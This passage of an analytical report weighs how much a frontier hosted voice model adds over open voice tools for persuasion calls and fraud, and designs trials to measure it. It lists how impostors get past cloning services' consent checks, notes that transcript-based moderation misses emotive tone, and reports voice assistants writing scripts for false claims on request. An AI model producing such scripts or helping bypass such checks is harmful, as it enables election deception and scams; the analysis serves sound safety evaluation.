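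Whether the frontier voice provides uplift depends on whether the operator is short of money or telephone numbers. An operator with $10,000 and unlimited numbers would change about 1,530 opinions with the open stack and about 790 with the frontier voice, but the open stack would have to dial nearly 1.4 million numbers. A campaign in a single district may have only 100,000. The frontier voice would then change 88 more opinions than the open stack, at an extra cost of about $20 each. Of those 88, 48 come from the frontier model's words, which an operator could also send through an open voice. The other 40 depend on the assumption that fewer people hang up on the frontier voice.

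The comparison also leaves out the cost of building an open stack. If building one cost $2,000 more than setting up the hosted service, the hosted service would be cheaper for any operation that needed to change fewer than about 330 opinions. Small operations therefore have more reason than large ones to use a hosted service.

If volunteers make the calls and the only expense is the telephone line, the cost of using human callers falls from $98 to about $1.20. Calling 100,000 numbers would still take them 1,450 hours.

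### What better speech can change

In this formula, speech quality affects the completion rate and the persuasion effect. A natural voice may stop people from hanging up, and a confident one may make the argument more convincing. Speech quality cannot affect the answer rate on a first call, because people decide whether to pick up before they hear anything. This is why Kramer chose a local number for the fake Biden call.

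A higher price does not always buy better speech. A hosted pipeline can cost less than GPT-Live, though the operator would have to manage interruptions. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* gives a price of 1.7 cents a minute for live transcription. Adding text-to-speech at the 2025 price brings the total to at most 3.2 cents a minute, excluding the text model.

Every method in the table needs telephone lines and people who answer. If a telephone company blocks the operator's numbers, none of the methods works. If the answer rate falls from 10% to 5%, each method changes half as many opinions from the same list. The automated systems' cost per changed opinion stays the same because their calls are billed only when answered, while the paid human caller's cost rises from $98 to about $153. Cheap calls could lower the answer rate, since people who receive more unwanted calls are likely to answer a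 smaller share of them.

OpenAI's limits on simultaneous sessions, which range from 25 in the lowest paid tier to 500 in the highest, are a weaker constraint. In the example, calling 100,000 numbers takes 28,000 connected minutes with the frontier voice. If the operator kept every session busy, that would take about 19 hours with 25 sessions and less than an hour with 500.

### OpenAI's limits on voices and words

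A hosted service can also stop a conversation before it has any effect. In the example, if OpenAI stopped 20% of the frontier voice's calls, the frontier voice would change 160 opinions, no more than an open voice reading frontier text. If OpenAI stopped 44%, the frontier voice would change no more opinions than the complete open stack.

The best-measured restriction is on whose voice GPT-4o could use. OpenAI trained it on examples spoken in an approved voice, then added a classifier, a separate model that compared the output with the chosen preset as GPT-4o spoke. If the voices didn't match, the classifier blocked the output. OpenAI reported its performance with two standard measures:

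Recall = mismatched voices caught / all mismatched voices

Precision = mismatched voices caught / all alarms

The classifier's recall was 1.0 in English and in other languages, and its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. It therefore caught every deviation that OpenAI considered meaningful, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. The test included other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings.

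Perfect recall is good evidence that the restriction worked, but OpenAI did not publish the number of test cases. If the test had 100 mismatched voices, catching all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, with a larger share of false alarms, because mismatches are much rarer there than in a test designed to produce them.

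OpenAI moderated content by transcribing what the user and GPT-4o said, running an existing text classifier over the transcript and blocking certain high-severity categories. "Your polling station has moved" produces the same transcript whether the voice sounds bored or frightened. The system therefore could not detect the emotive delivery that worried OpenAI's red teamers, and could block such speech only if the words themselves were objectionable.

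OpenAI blocked requests for erotic or violent speech partly because such content might be more evocative aloud than in writing, but it enforced this rule too by checking a transcript of the request.

GPT-4o's safety training carried over well from text to speech. In OpenAI's tests, the model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. But OpenAI found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made it less safe, and phone calls often contain all of these.

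OpenAI published no precision or recall figures for voice matching in GPT-Live. It says it applies the same monitoring and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models, so it can act against an account as well as a single reply.

Developers now have a much wider choice of voices than ordinary users. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users nine voices and has safeguards to stop GPT-Live from imitating a real person. Any API customer can create a voice by describing it in writing, and OpenAI asks for no consent recording because the process uses no sample of anyone's speech. A written description is a poor way to copy a particular person, but an operator could use it to test many different voices on listeners, which was previously an advantage of open tools.

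According to OpenAI's *Text to speech*, only eligible customers can copy a real voice, and they must supply a voice sample and a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase. Microsoft requires a similar spoken statement, in which the speaker gives their name and the name of the company that will use the voice.

### Consent checks at commercial cloning services

Many specialist services have been less strict. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) reviewed products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Four of the six took no basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning.

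| Service | Consent check in the 2025 review | How an impostor could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | The user ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | Make a false declaration |
| Resemble AI | The user records speech in real time for the first clone | Play a recording into the microphone |
| Descript | The speaker reads a consent statement | Generate the statement with another cloning tool |

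NBC Miami reported that Consumer Reports easily got round Resemble AI's check, one of the two better ones, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) added that the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. A restriction can therefore reduce harm by making the imitation worse, even when it doesn't prevent cloning.

Anyone who can generate a fake consent statement to pass Descript's check already has another tool that can clone the voice, so Descript could add only better quality or convenience. Without such a tool, an impostor would find the check difficult to defeat.

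Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the review covered only six companies, that it relied partly on information they supplied, and that some did not respond. The review also describes products as they were in early 2025, so it can't show how all six work now.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the group in July, describes newer tests of one of these services, Speechify. The service asked users to read a script aloud but did not check that they read the right words, and users could skip the step by uploading a file. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify also generated audio of familiar scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. The document presents one side of a legal case, but others can easily test its claims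 about the product.

Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month and includes credits for 120 minutes of speech, or about 16 cents a minute. According to the complaint, the company always charges for a full year, so the initial cost would be $228. That is more than the $150 Kramer's father paid for the Biden recording, but it would cover far more audio. All of these amounts are trivial for an organised campaign.

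### Voice assistants and false claims

A service can restrict what it says as well as whose voice it uses. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested this for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sources. They gave three voice assistants 20 false claims about health, American politics, world news and foreign disinformation. For each claim, they used one prompt asking whether it was true, one assuming it was, and one requesting a script that presented it as fact.

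| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice repeated the claim | Gemini Live repeated the claim | Alexa+ repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading question | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malicious request | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 13 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The opening of NewsGuard's report swaps the malicious-request rates for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the report's totals fit only the figures above. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* also gives the figures above, taken from NewsGuard's chart. The swap matters little in practice because the two assistants differed by only one claim. With only 20 malicious requests, ChatGPT's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

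Refusals seemed to depend more on the subject of the claim than on the assistant. ChatGPT refused all five malicious requests about health and Gemini refused four, but both produced a radio-style report claiming that the children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort. The assistants may have stricter rules on health, or there may be more material debunking vaccine myths than a recent rumour about a fire.

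Alexa+ complied with none of NewsGuard's 20 malicious requests, which shows that a voice assistant can refuse them. With so few requests, though, its true compliance rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. Amazon credited its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations, but NewsGuard could not check how these worked. Repeating the audit now could give different results, since NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that companies adjust their models and new fact-checks appear. The audit also predates GPT-Live.

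The audit measured how often the assistants complied, not whether listeners believed the claims, and it didn't compare the assistants with text-to-speech software. Open text-to-speech software would have read all 20 false scripts aloud, while ChatGPT read 10 and Gemini read 9. The assistants were therefore less reliable than free software for someone who already had a script.

### Imitation and conversation on the same service

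Because of these restrictions, a service can provide almost no uplift for imitation but some for conversation. If a campaign wants a call in a governor's voice, GPT-Live's safeguards should block it, and the campaign cannot provide the governor's recorded consent. GPT-Live adds nothing in this case because the campaign can use an open cloning tool, as it would have done if GPT-Live did not exist.

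The same campaign might argue against the governor's fuel tax in an openly artificial voice, without copying anybody and with accurate figures. There is no obvious reason for the voice-matching classifier or a transcript check to stop that call. If GPT-Live keeps more people on the line than an open stack, the campaign gets the full benefit.

Hosted services restrict voice imitation most strictly, but open tools already imitate voices well. The services limit conversation less, though a frontier product is more likely to have an advantage there. A developer that reported how well it blocks voice cloning would be describing a real safeguard, but blocking cloning removes little of the uplift from frontier speech.

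Some frauds combine an imitation of a particular person with a voice that could be anyone's. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), a Philadelphia lawyer describes a tearful call from someone who sounded like his son and said he was in jail after a car accident. The scam ended with instructions to wire money to a man who claimed to be the son's attorney. Only the son had to sound like a particular person, so a fraudster could in principle use an open clone for the son and a hosted model for the attorney. The hosted service could then detect the fraud only from the words or the pattern of calls. The lawyer kept his money because his son phoned him in time, which would have stopped the scam whatever voice the fraudster used.

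### Labels, watermarks and caller authentication

Some protections require disclosure instead of preventing use. OpenAI, for example, requires its text-to-speech customers to tell listeners that the voice is synthetic. A fraudster can ignore this rule until OpenAI notices and closes the account. The earlier experiment on AI labels suggests that disclosure may also do little to limit persuasion.

Legal duties apply to open voice tools as well as hosted ones. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Its exemption for open-source software does not extend to these duties. In the United States, the FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, which generally requires the recipient's consent. However, authorities have to find the operator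 before they can enforce these rules.

Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from ChatGPT Voice and OpenAI's API has carried SynthID, an inaudible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the system and a public tool that checks for the mark. A journalist could upload a suspicious clip and learn that it came from OpenAI.

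The tool is less useful for ruling out AI-generated speech. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that editing or compression can weaken the watermark and that the tool doesn't detect audio from other companies' models. A fake made with an open text-to-speech tool would therefore return "not detected", as would a genuine recording. The API also accepts only files of 60 seconds or less and strictly limits the number of checks. Someone on a live call has no file to upload, and may already have been persuaded or deceived by the time they have made a recording.

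Caller authentication works the same way whether the voice is real or synthetic. American telephone companies use STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company that originates a call digitally signs it to vouch that the caller has the right to use the displayed number. This helps against callers who display someone else's number, but only if the company checks its customers. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest level of approval, although Kramer had no right to the number he displayed. An operator that calls from its own number passes the check legitimately.

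| Protection | Hosted frontier voice | Commercial cloning service | Open tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying a person | Preset voices or recorded consent | Often only a declaration in 2025 | None the operator can't remove |
| Checks on the words | Yes, but not on tone | None found in the 2026 Speechify tests | None the operator can't remove |
| Watermark | Yes, at OpenAI | Depends on the service | Operator can remove it |
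| Disclosure laws | Apply | Apply | Apply, but the operator may be hard to find |
| Caller authentication | Applies to the call | Applies to the call | Applies to the call |

Developers' threat reports on accounts banned for abuse can provide evidence that people misuse hosted voices. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because a company can report only what it detects. A developer that looks harder will find more cases, even if its service is no more dangerous. No company can compile an equivalent report on open tools, because audio made with them never passes through a developer's servers. Comparing the number of reported cases would therefore make hosted services look worse than open ones.

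Investigations of individual cases can be more informative when they identify the tool used. The Biden recording was made with ElevenLabs, a hosted service, so hosting alone did not prevent the misuse.

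## How to design an evaluation that isolates speech

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's voice with human speakers, and Frantzi and colleagues compared spoken conversation with no conversation, so neither experiment measured what a frontier voice adds over an open one. To measure that, an experiment has to vary three things separately: the language model that chooses the words (frontier or open), the channel that delivers them (text, open voice, frontier voice or human voice) and the format (recorded clip or live conversation). Testing every combination requires 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 arms, plus a control group that receives no message, for a total of 17.

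### Which arms to compare

Few evaluators need all 17, because two arms that differ in the right way are enough to answer most questions.

| Question | Difference between arms |
|---|---|
| What does frontier speech add for someone who already has the frontier model's words? | Frontier words in a frontier voice − the same words in an open voice |
| What does any adequate voice add? | Frontier words in an open voice − the same words as text |
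| How does the frontier voice compare with a person? | Frontier words in a frontier voice − the same words in a human voice |
| What does the frontier language model add? | Frontier words in an open voice − an open model's words in that voice |
| What does the whole product add? | Frontier words in a frontier voice − an open model's words in an open voice |
| What does conversation add? | Conversation − clip, with the same model and voice |

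The top row estimates the uplift of speech, so an evaluator with money for only two arms should choose the two in that row. Text is the most useful addition, because uplift depends on the best alternative, which may be text. A control group is also useful because it shows whether either voice changes anyone's mind. If neither does, the lack of a difference between them may only mean that the script was bad.

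Each arm also needs several voices. Suppose, for illustration, that the persuasiveness of each tool's voices has a standard deviation of 1 point on a 100-point scale. With one voice per tool, the choice of voices alone gives the comparison a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points, however many people listen. Using ten voices per tool reduces it to about 0.45 points.

A better solution is to recruit speakers and clone each person's voice with both tools, where the hosted service allows it. Differences between speakers then largely cancel out, and the same people can read the script themselves for the human arm. Wei and colleagues provide a checklist for reporting human baselines like this one.

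### Holding the words fixed

An evaluator can compare two text-to-speech programs by giving both the same script. A native speech-to-speech model is harder to test because one network produces the words and the sound together. It may paraphrase a script or refuse to read it. If it generates its own argument, the wording will vary between listeners and may differ from the model's text output. Comparing that speech with a separately written script read by an open text-to-speech program would mix the effect of the words with the effect of the voice.

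To compare the two voices on identical words, the evaluator can record the speech-to-speech model's message, correct a transcript by hand and have an open text-to-speech tool read it to other listeners. However, some of the wording may be suited to the model's own delivery, such as a joke that works only in a sarcastic tone. The evaluator can check for this by having both tools read a script written without either voice in mind.

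Replaying a transcript works less well for a conversation. Suppose the frontier model persuaded a listener by asking about her journey to work and then answering her objection about buses. If that exchange is replayed in an open text-to-speech voice, a new listener only overhears it. He cannot interrupt, nothing responds to his tone, and the answers may not address his own doubts. The replay shows how the sound of the voice affects a bystander, but not how the voice affects someone taking part in the conversation.

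Relaying the conversation live comes closer. The speech-to-speech model listens and composes its replies as usual, but software mutes its voice, transcribes each reply and passes the text to an open voice. The replies then answer the person who is actually on the line. Because the relay adds a delay, the evaluator needs a third arm in which people hear the frontier voice with the same delay:

Frontier voice − relayed open voice = (frontier voice − delayed frontier voice) + (delayed frontier voice − relayed open voice)

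The first bracket estimates the effect of timing, and the second estimates the effect of sound. The timing estimate may be too high for a full-duplex model, because the added delay would make its "mhmm" arrive in the middle of the listener's next sentence, which would not happen with a pipeline designed around its own delay.

Even with a relay, conversations will diverge after the first reply, because people who like a voice may say more to it. This divergence is an effect of the voice, so the evaluator should measure it rather than try to remove it. One way is to label the rhetorical techniques in each transcript, such as introducing evidence or changing the subject. Frantzi and colleagues had another company's language model do this for 452 transcripts, and its labels matched human coding 92.1% of the time on a test sample of 19. If similar labels showed that the frontier voice presented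 much more evidence in the time available, part of its advantage would come from that additional evidence.

### How many listeners the test needs

For a comparison of two arms, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²(1 − r²)/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, σ is the standard deviation of people's opinions, and r is the correlation between their opinions before and after the message. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

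Detecting a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 requires n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 = 9,800 participants per arm if the evaluator asks for opinions only afterwards, so that r is zero. Asking beforehand as well reduces that number because most of the variation between people was there before they heard anything. At a correlation of 0.9, earlier opinions account for 81% of the variation in later ones, so the evaluation requires only 19% as many participants, or about 1,860 per arm.

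| Correlation (r) | Listeners per arm to detect 1 point | Listeners per arm to detect half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no earlier measurement) | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| 0.5 | 7,350 | 29,400 |
| 0.7 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,860 | 7,450 |

A correlation of 0.9 is plausible when the two answers are minutes apart, but persuasion can lower it because some people change their answers much more than others. The evaluator should estimate the correlation in a pilot study before choosing a sample size. The earlier question could also make people stick to their first answer. To reduce this risk, Frantzi and colleagues asked only one question about feminism, alongside two unrelated ones on social media and climate change.

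The evaluation needs thousands of listeners only if it has to detect small differences. Van Zant and Berger's speakers gained about 0.15 standard deviations by trying to persuade, which is 3.75 points on this scale. About 130 listeners per arm would be enough to detect an advantage that large at a correlation of 0.9.

An interaction needs more people still. An evaluator might want to know whether the frontier voice's advantage is greater in conversation than in clips:

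Interaction = (frontier − open voice in conversation) − (frontier − open voice in clips)

The interaction estimate contains the random error of four averages instead of two, so its variance is twice as large. Each arm needs twice as many people, and there are twice as many arms. Detecting a 1-point interaction takes about 14,900 people in total, compared with 3,700 for a 1-point difference between two arms. If the interaction is only half a point, the total is nearly 60,000. An evaluator who mainly wants to know the uplift in conversation should compare the two voices only in conversation, without trying to show that the result differs from the one for clips.

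### Showing that a difference is small

Finding no significant difference does not show that the uplift is zero. Suppose a trial with 500 people per arm finds that the frontier voice is 0.3 points more persuasive. Under the assumptions above, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.7 points, so the result isn't significant but is compatible with an uplift of more than 1.5 points. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by running a small trial.

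An equivalence test requires the evaluator to show that the voices are alike. Before the trial, the evaluator chooses a margin, say 1 point in either direction. The voices count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies inside that margin. The interval is 90% because the test amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With 500 people per arm, the interval in the example runs from −0.8 to 1.4, so the trial fails to show equivalence. With about 2,030 per arm, the same 0.3-point difference would have an interval from −0.3 to 0.9 and would pass. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero.

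Only the upper limit matters for a safety claim, because a frontier voice that persuades less than an open one is not a safety concern. Testing the upper limit alone requires about 1,470 people per arm.

The margin should depend on how much harm the evaluator is prepared to overlook. A margin of one point on a 100-point scale might be reasonable for a telephone campaign in a single town. Across a million listeners, though, an average shift of one point is as much total movement as 10,000 people each going from one end of the scale to the other. The evaluator has to publish the margin in advance, because anyone who has seen the result can choose a margin wide enough to contain it.

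### Equal effort on both tools

A team that spends a month adjusting the frontier voice and an afternoon on the open one will probably overestimate the frontier model's uplift, because the result will also reflect the difference in effort.

The evaluator could give two equally skilled people the same hours, budget for trial listeners and number of voices to try, then have them swap tools and repeat the exercise. Both should choose their settings using trial listeners who are excluded from the final test, because the voice that scores best out of 20 with one group probably owes part of its score to luck. The trial should compare the tools at more than one level of effort, such as an hour each, which is realistic for a prankster, and a month each, which is closer to what a state agency could spend. If the frontier voice leads after an hour but not after a month, the frontier tool's advantage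 is that it saves time.

### What to measure, and when

An evaluation should measure an outcome that matches the use the evaluator is worried about, even though stated opinion is convenient to measure. For a false clip, that outcome is belief in the clip's claim, while for an imitation it is whether listeners accept the speaker's identity and would do what the speaker asks. Behaviour is better evidence than stated intention. Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away part of a real bonus, and an evaluator could also count how many sign a petition or ask for more information.

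Trials that measure behaviour often need large samples, because most actions can't be measured beforehand the way attitudes can with a survey question. A trial needs about 3,830 people per arm to detect an increase from 10% to 12% in the share of people who sign a petition.

The evaluator should also compare how many people leave early with each voice. If more people leave conversations with the open voice, those who remain are probably the ones who were easiest to interest, and comparing only the people who finished would make that voice look more persuasive than it is. The evaluator should therefore ask everyone for their final opinion, including those who left early. Participants should be able to leave without losing pay, because otherwise they will put up with pauses that would make them hang up on a real caller.

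Misinformation tests can leave participants misinformed. Evaluators can use invented claims about fictional places or products and correct them afterwards. Frantzi and colleagues told participants at the end what the study was for, which instructions the model had received and that language models can be inaccurate.

The delay before a follow-up should match the threat, but a difference between voices may be impossible to measure in practice after several months. If a 1-point uplift faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' text experiments, only 0.15 points would remain after five to ten months, and a study would need about 86,000 people per arm to detect it. A follow-up after a week or a month is more realistic.

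An evaluation should report each language separately, because an average can hide the languages where frontier speech adds the most. If the uplift were 0.2 points in English and 4 points in a language that open voices pronounce badly (invented figures), the average of 2.1 would be wrong for both. Testing whether the uplift differs between two languages means testing another interaction, which requires a larger sample. A sensible compromise is to run one trial in a major language and one in a language where open tools perform poorly, with native speakers checking the scripts for both.

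### With and without safeguards

An evaluator can test the frontier model as released to the public or with its restrictions switched off. Ziosi and colleagues describe how mature industries separately measure inherent risk, the risk before any protective measures, and residual risk, the risk that remains after them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that companies rarely evaluate both versions of a model, and argues that relying on either alone can be misleading.

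For speech, the unrestricted test measures the uplift an actor would get if the safeguards failed, and the restricted one measures what an actor can get today. Refusals need careful treatment in the restricted test. Dropping them from the data would make the safeguards appear useless, while counting each one as zero persuasion would assume that the actor gives up. An actor who has an open voice will normally use it instead:

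Uplift with safeguards = (1 − refusal rate) × uplift when the service complies

If the frontier voice adds 1 point and the service refuses half of all requests, the uplift is half a point. This applies only when the service refuses before the message goes out. If it cuts off a call that has already begun, the actor may lose that listener altogether, which could make the uplift negative.

Outside researchers can run the restricted test on their own, but they need the developer's help to run the test with safeguards off. The paper on safety evaluations recommends requiring developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. That would allow some scrutiny without publishing instructions for making a voice more persuasive.

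### Fixed and moving baselines

Even a good trial measures uplift only at the time it is run. The next release will need its own trial, and the evaluator will have to decide whether to compare that release with the same baseline or with the tools available by then.

Suppose five releases in a row each persuade 5% more than the one before. The fifth then persuades 28% more than the original model (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). A developer with a 10% limit who compares each release only with its predecessor would never reach the limit, even though the second release already exceeds it when compared with the original. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep".

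Low statistical power makes the problem worse. If the original frontier voice shifted opinion by 6.5 points, each release adds between 0.3 and 0.4 points. A trial with 1,860 people per arm would detect a gain that small less than a fifth of the time, so most of the five reports would find no significant difference. The same trial would almost certainly detect the total gain of 1.8 points. Adding up the five comparisons would be less precise than comparing directly with the original, because their errors accumulate. The sum would have a margin of error of about ±1.6 points, compared with ±0.7 for the direct comparison.

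Open voices improve too. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the open voice starts at 6 points and also gains 5% at each step.

| Baseline for the fifth release, which shifts opinion by 8.3 points | Effect of the baseline | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Previous frontier release | 7.9 points | 0.4 |
| Current open voice | 7.7 points | 0.6 |
| Original frontier voice | 6.5 points | 1.8 |
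| Original open voice | 6 points | 2.3 |

The argument against a fixed baseline is that it attributes existing risk to a new model. Of the 2.3 points in the bottom row, about 1.7 come from improvements in open voices, and cancelling the frontier release would not remove them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If telephone companies stopped filtering calls, every voice would do more harm than before, and a fixed baseline would attribute the increase to the next model. The Forum also warns that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while competitors ignore the standard.

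This is a valid objection to measuring uplift against a fixed baseline, because an actor could use today's open voice instead. In the example, however, the uplift over the current open voice barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.6 points, and only the fixed baseline shows that voices from every source have become 28% more persuasive.

Evaluators should therefore report both figures. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers at least to state which baseline they use, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk of all models before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's mid-2025 policy was a partial precedent. It used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards, but allowed the company to consider other developers' conduct when deciding which safeguards to require.

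Risk creep occurs when the baseline moves with current technology and each release is allowed to add some risk. If the rule permits no increase, risk cannot accumulate this way even with a moving baseline. Williams and colleagues mention such a rule in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones.

A named open model, with a saved copy of its weights, is a better fixed baseline for speech than a date, which is too vague. "2023 technology" might suggest a world without convincing fakes, even though the Slovak recording appeared in September of that year. Hosted models are less suitable because developers regularly retire them, and Kapoor and colleagues note that this has already undermined attempts to reproduce research. The evaluator should also play the archived voice to new listeners in each trial. People have become more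 suspicious of recordings since 2021, so an old score for the open voice may no longer hold.

A developer's own products can also distort a moving baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes the company's own AI systems or only its competitors'. A developer that includes its previous voice in the baseline can make its next one look harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a slippery slope for developers to justify each open release by comparing it with their previous one.

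### When to test again

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues proposed "delta evaluation triggers", which are changes that oblige a developer to retest the affected components. The triggers are material changes to a model's training data, post-training methods, architecture, ability to use tools and act as an agent, or method of release. The proposal concerns open-weight models and does not discuss speech, but hosted voices change in similar ways.

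Several recent changes to GPT-Live would plausibly qualify. Opening it to outside developers, who can connect it to the telephone network, changed the method of release. Letting them design new voices changed what an operator can do with it, and replacing the text model behind it changes the arguments it delivers. The rule would also make it harder for Google to rely on tests of text models when it assesses an audio model, because a model that produces speech directly has a different architecture.

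Retesting only the components that changed is less expensive than repeating the full test. If the developer replaces the text model, the evaluator can start by comparing the old and new models' words in writing. If only the voice changes, the evaluator needs to have the frontier and open voices read the same script again. The evaluator should still repeat the full test occasionally, because testing components separately would miss a combination that works better than its parts, such as a new text model whose writing is especially effective when spoken.

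The proposal has two gaps when applied to speech. One is the word "material", because a developer could divide a large improvement into ten updates, each too small to count. A cumulative trigger would prevent this by requiring a test once the changes since the last full evaluation are material in total, or after a fixed period such as a year. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability have shifted the threshold for release.

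The other gap is that all five triggers concern the developer's own model, while uplift also depends on the alternatives. GPT-Live's uplift falls if someone releases an open voice that handles interruptions just as well, and rises if a court forces the main download sites to remove cloning tools. An evaluator should therefore also retest when a new open model takes the lead in listening tests, when an open tool becomes available as a simple phone app, or when telephone companies start screening for synthetic speech. The evaluator can test a new open voice directly, but a comparison with a competitor's unreleased model would have to rely on what that company chose to publish.
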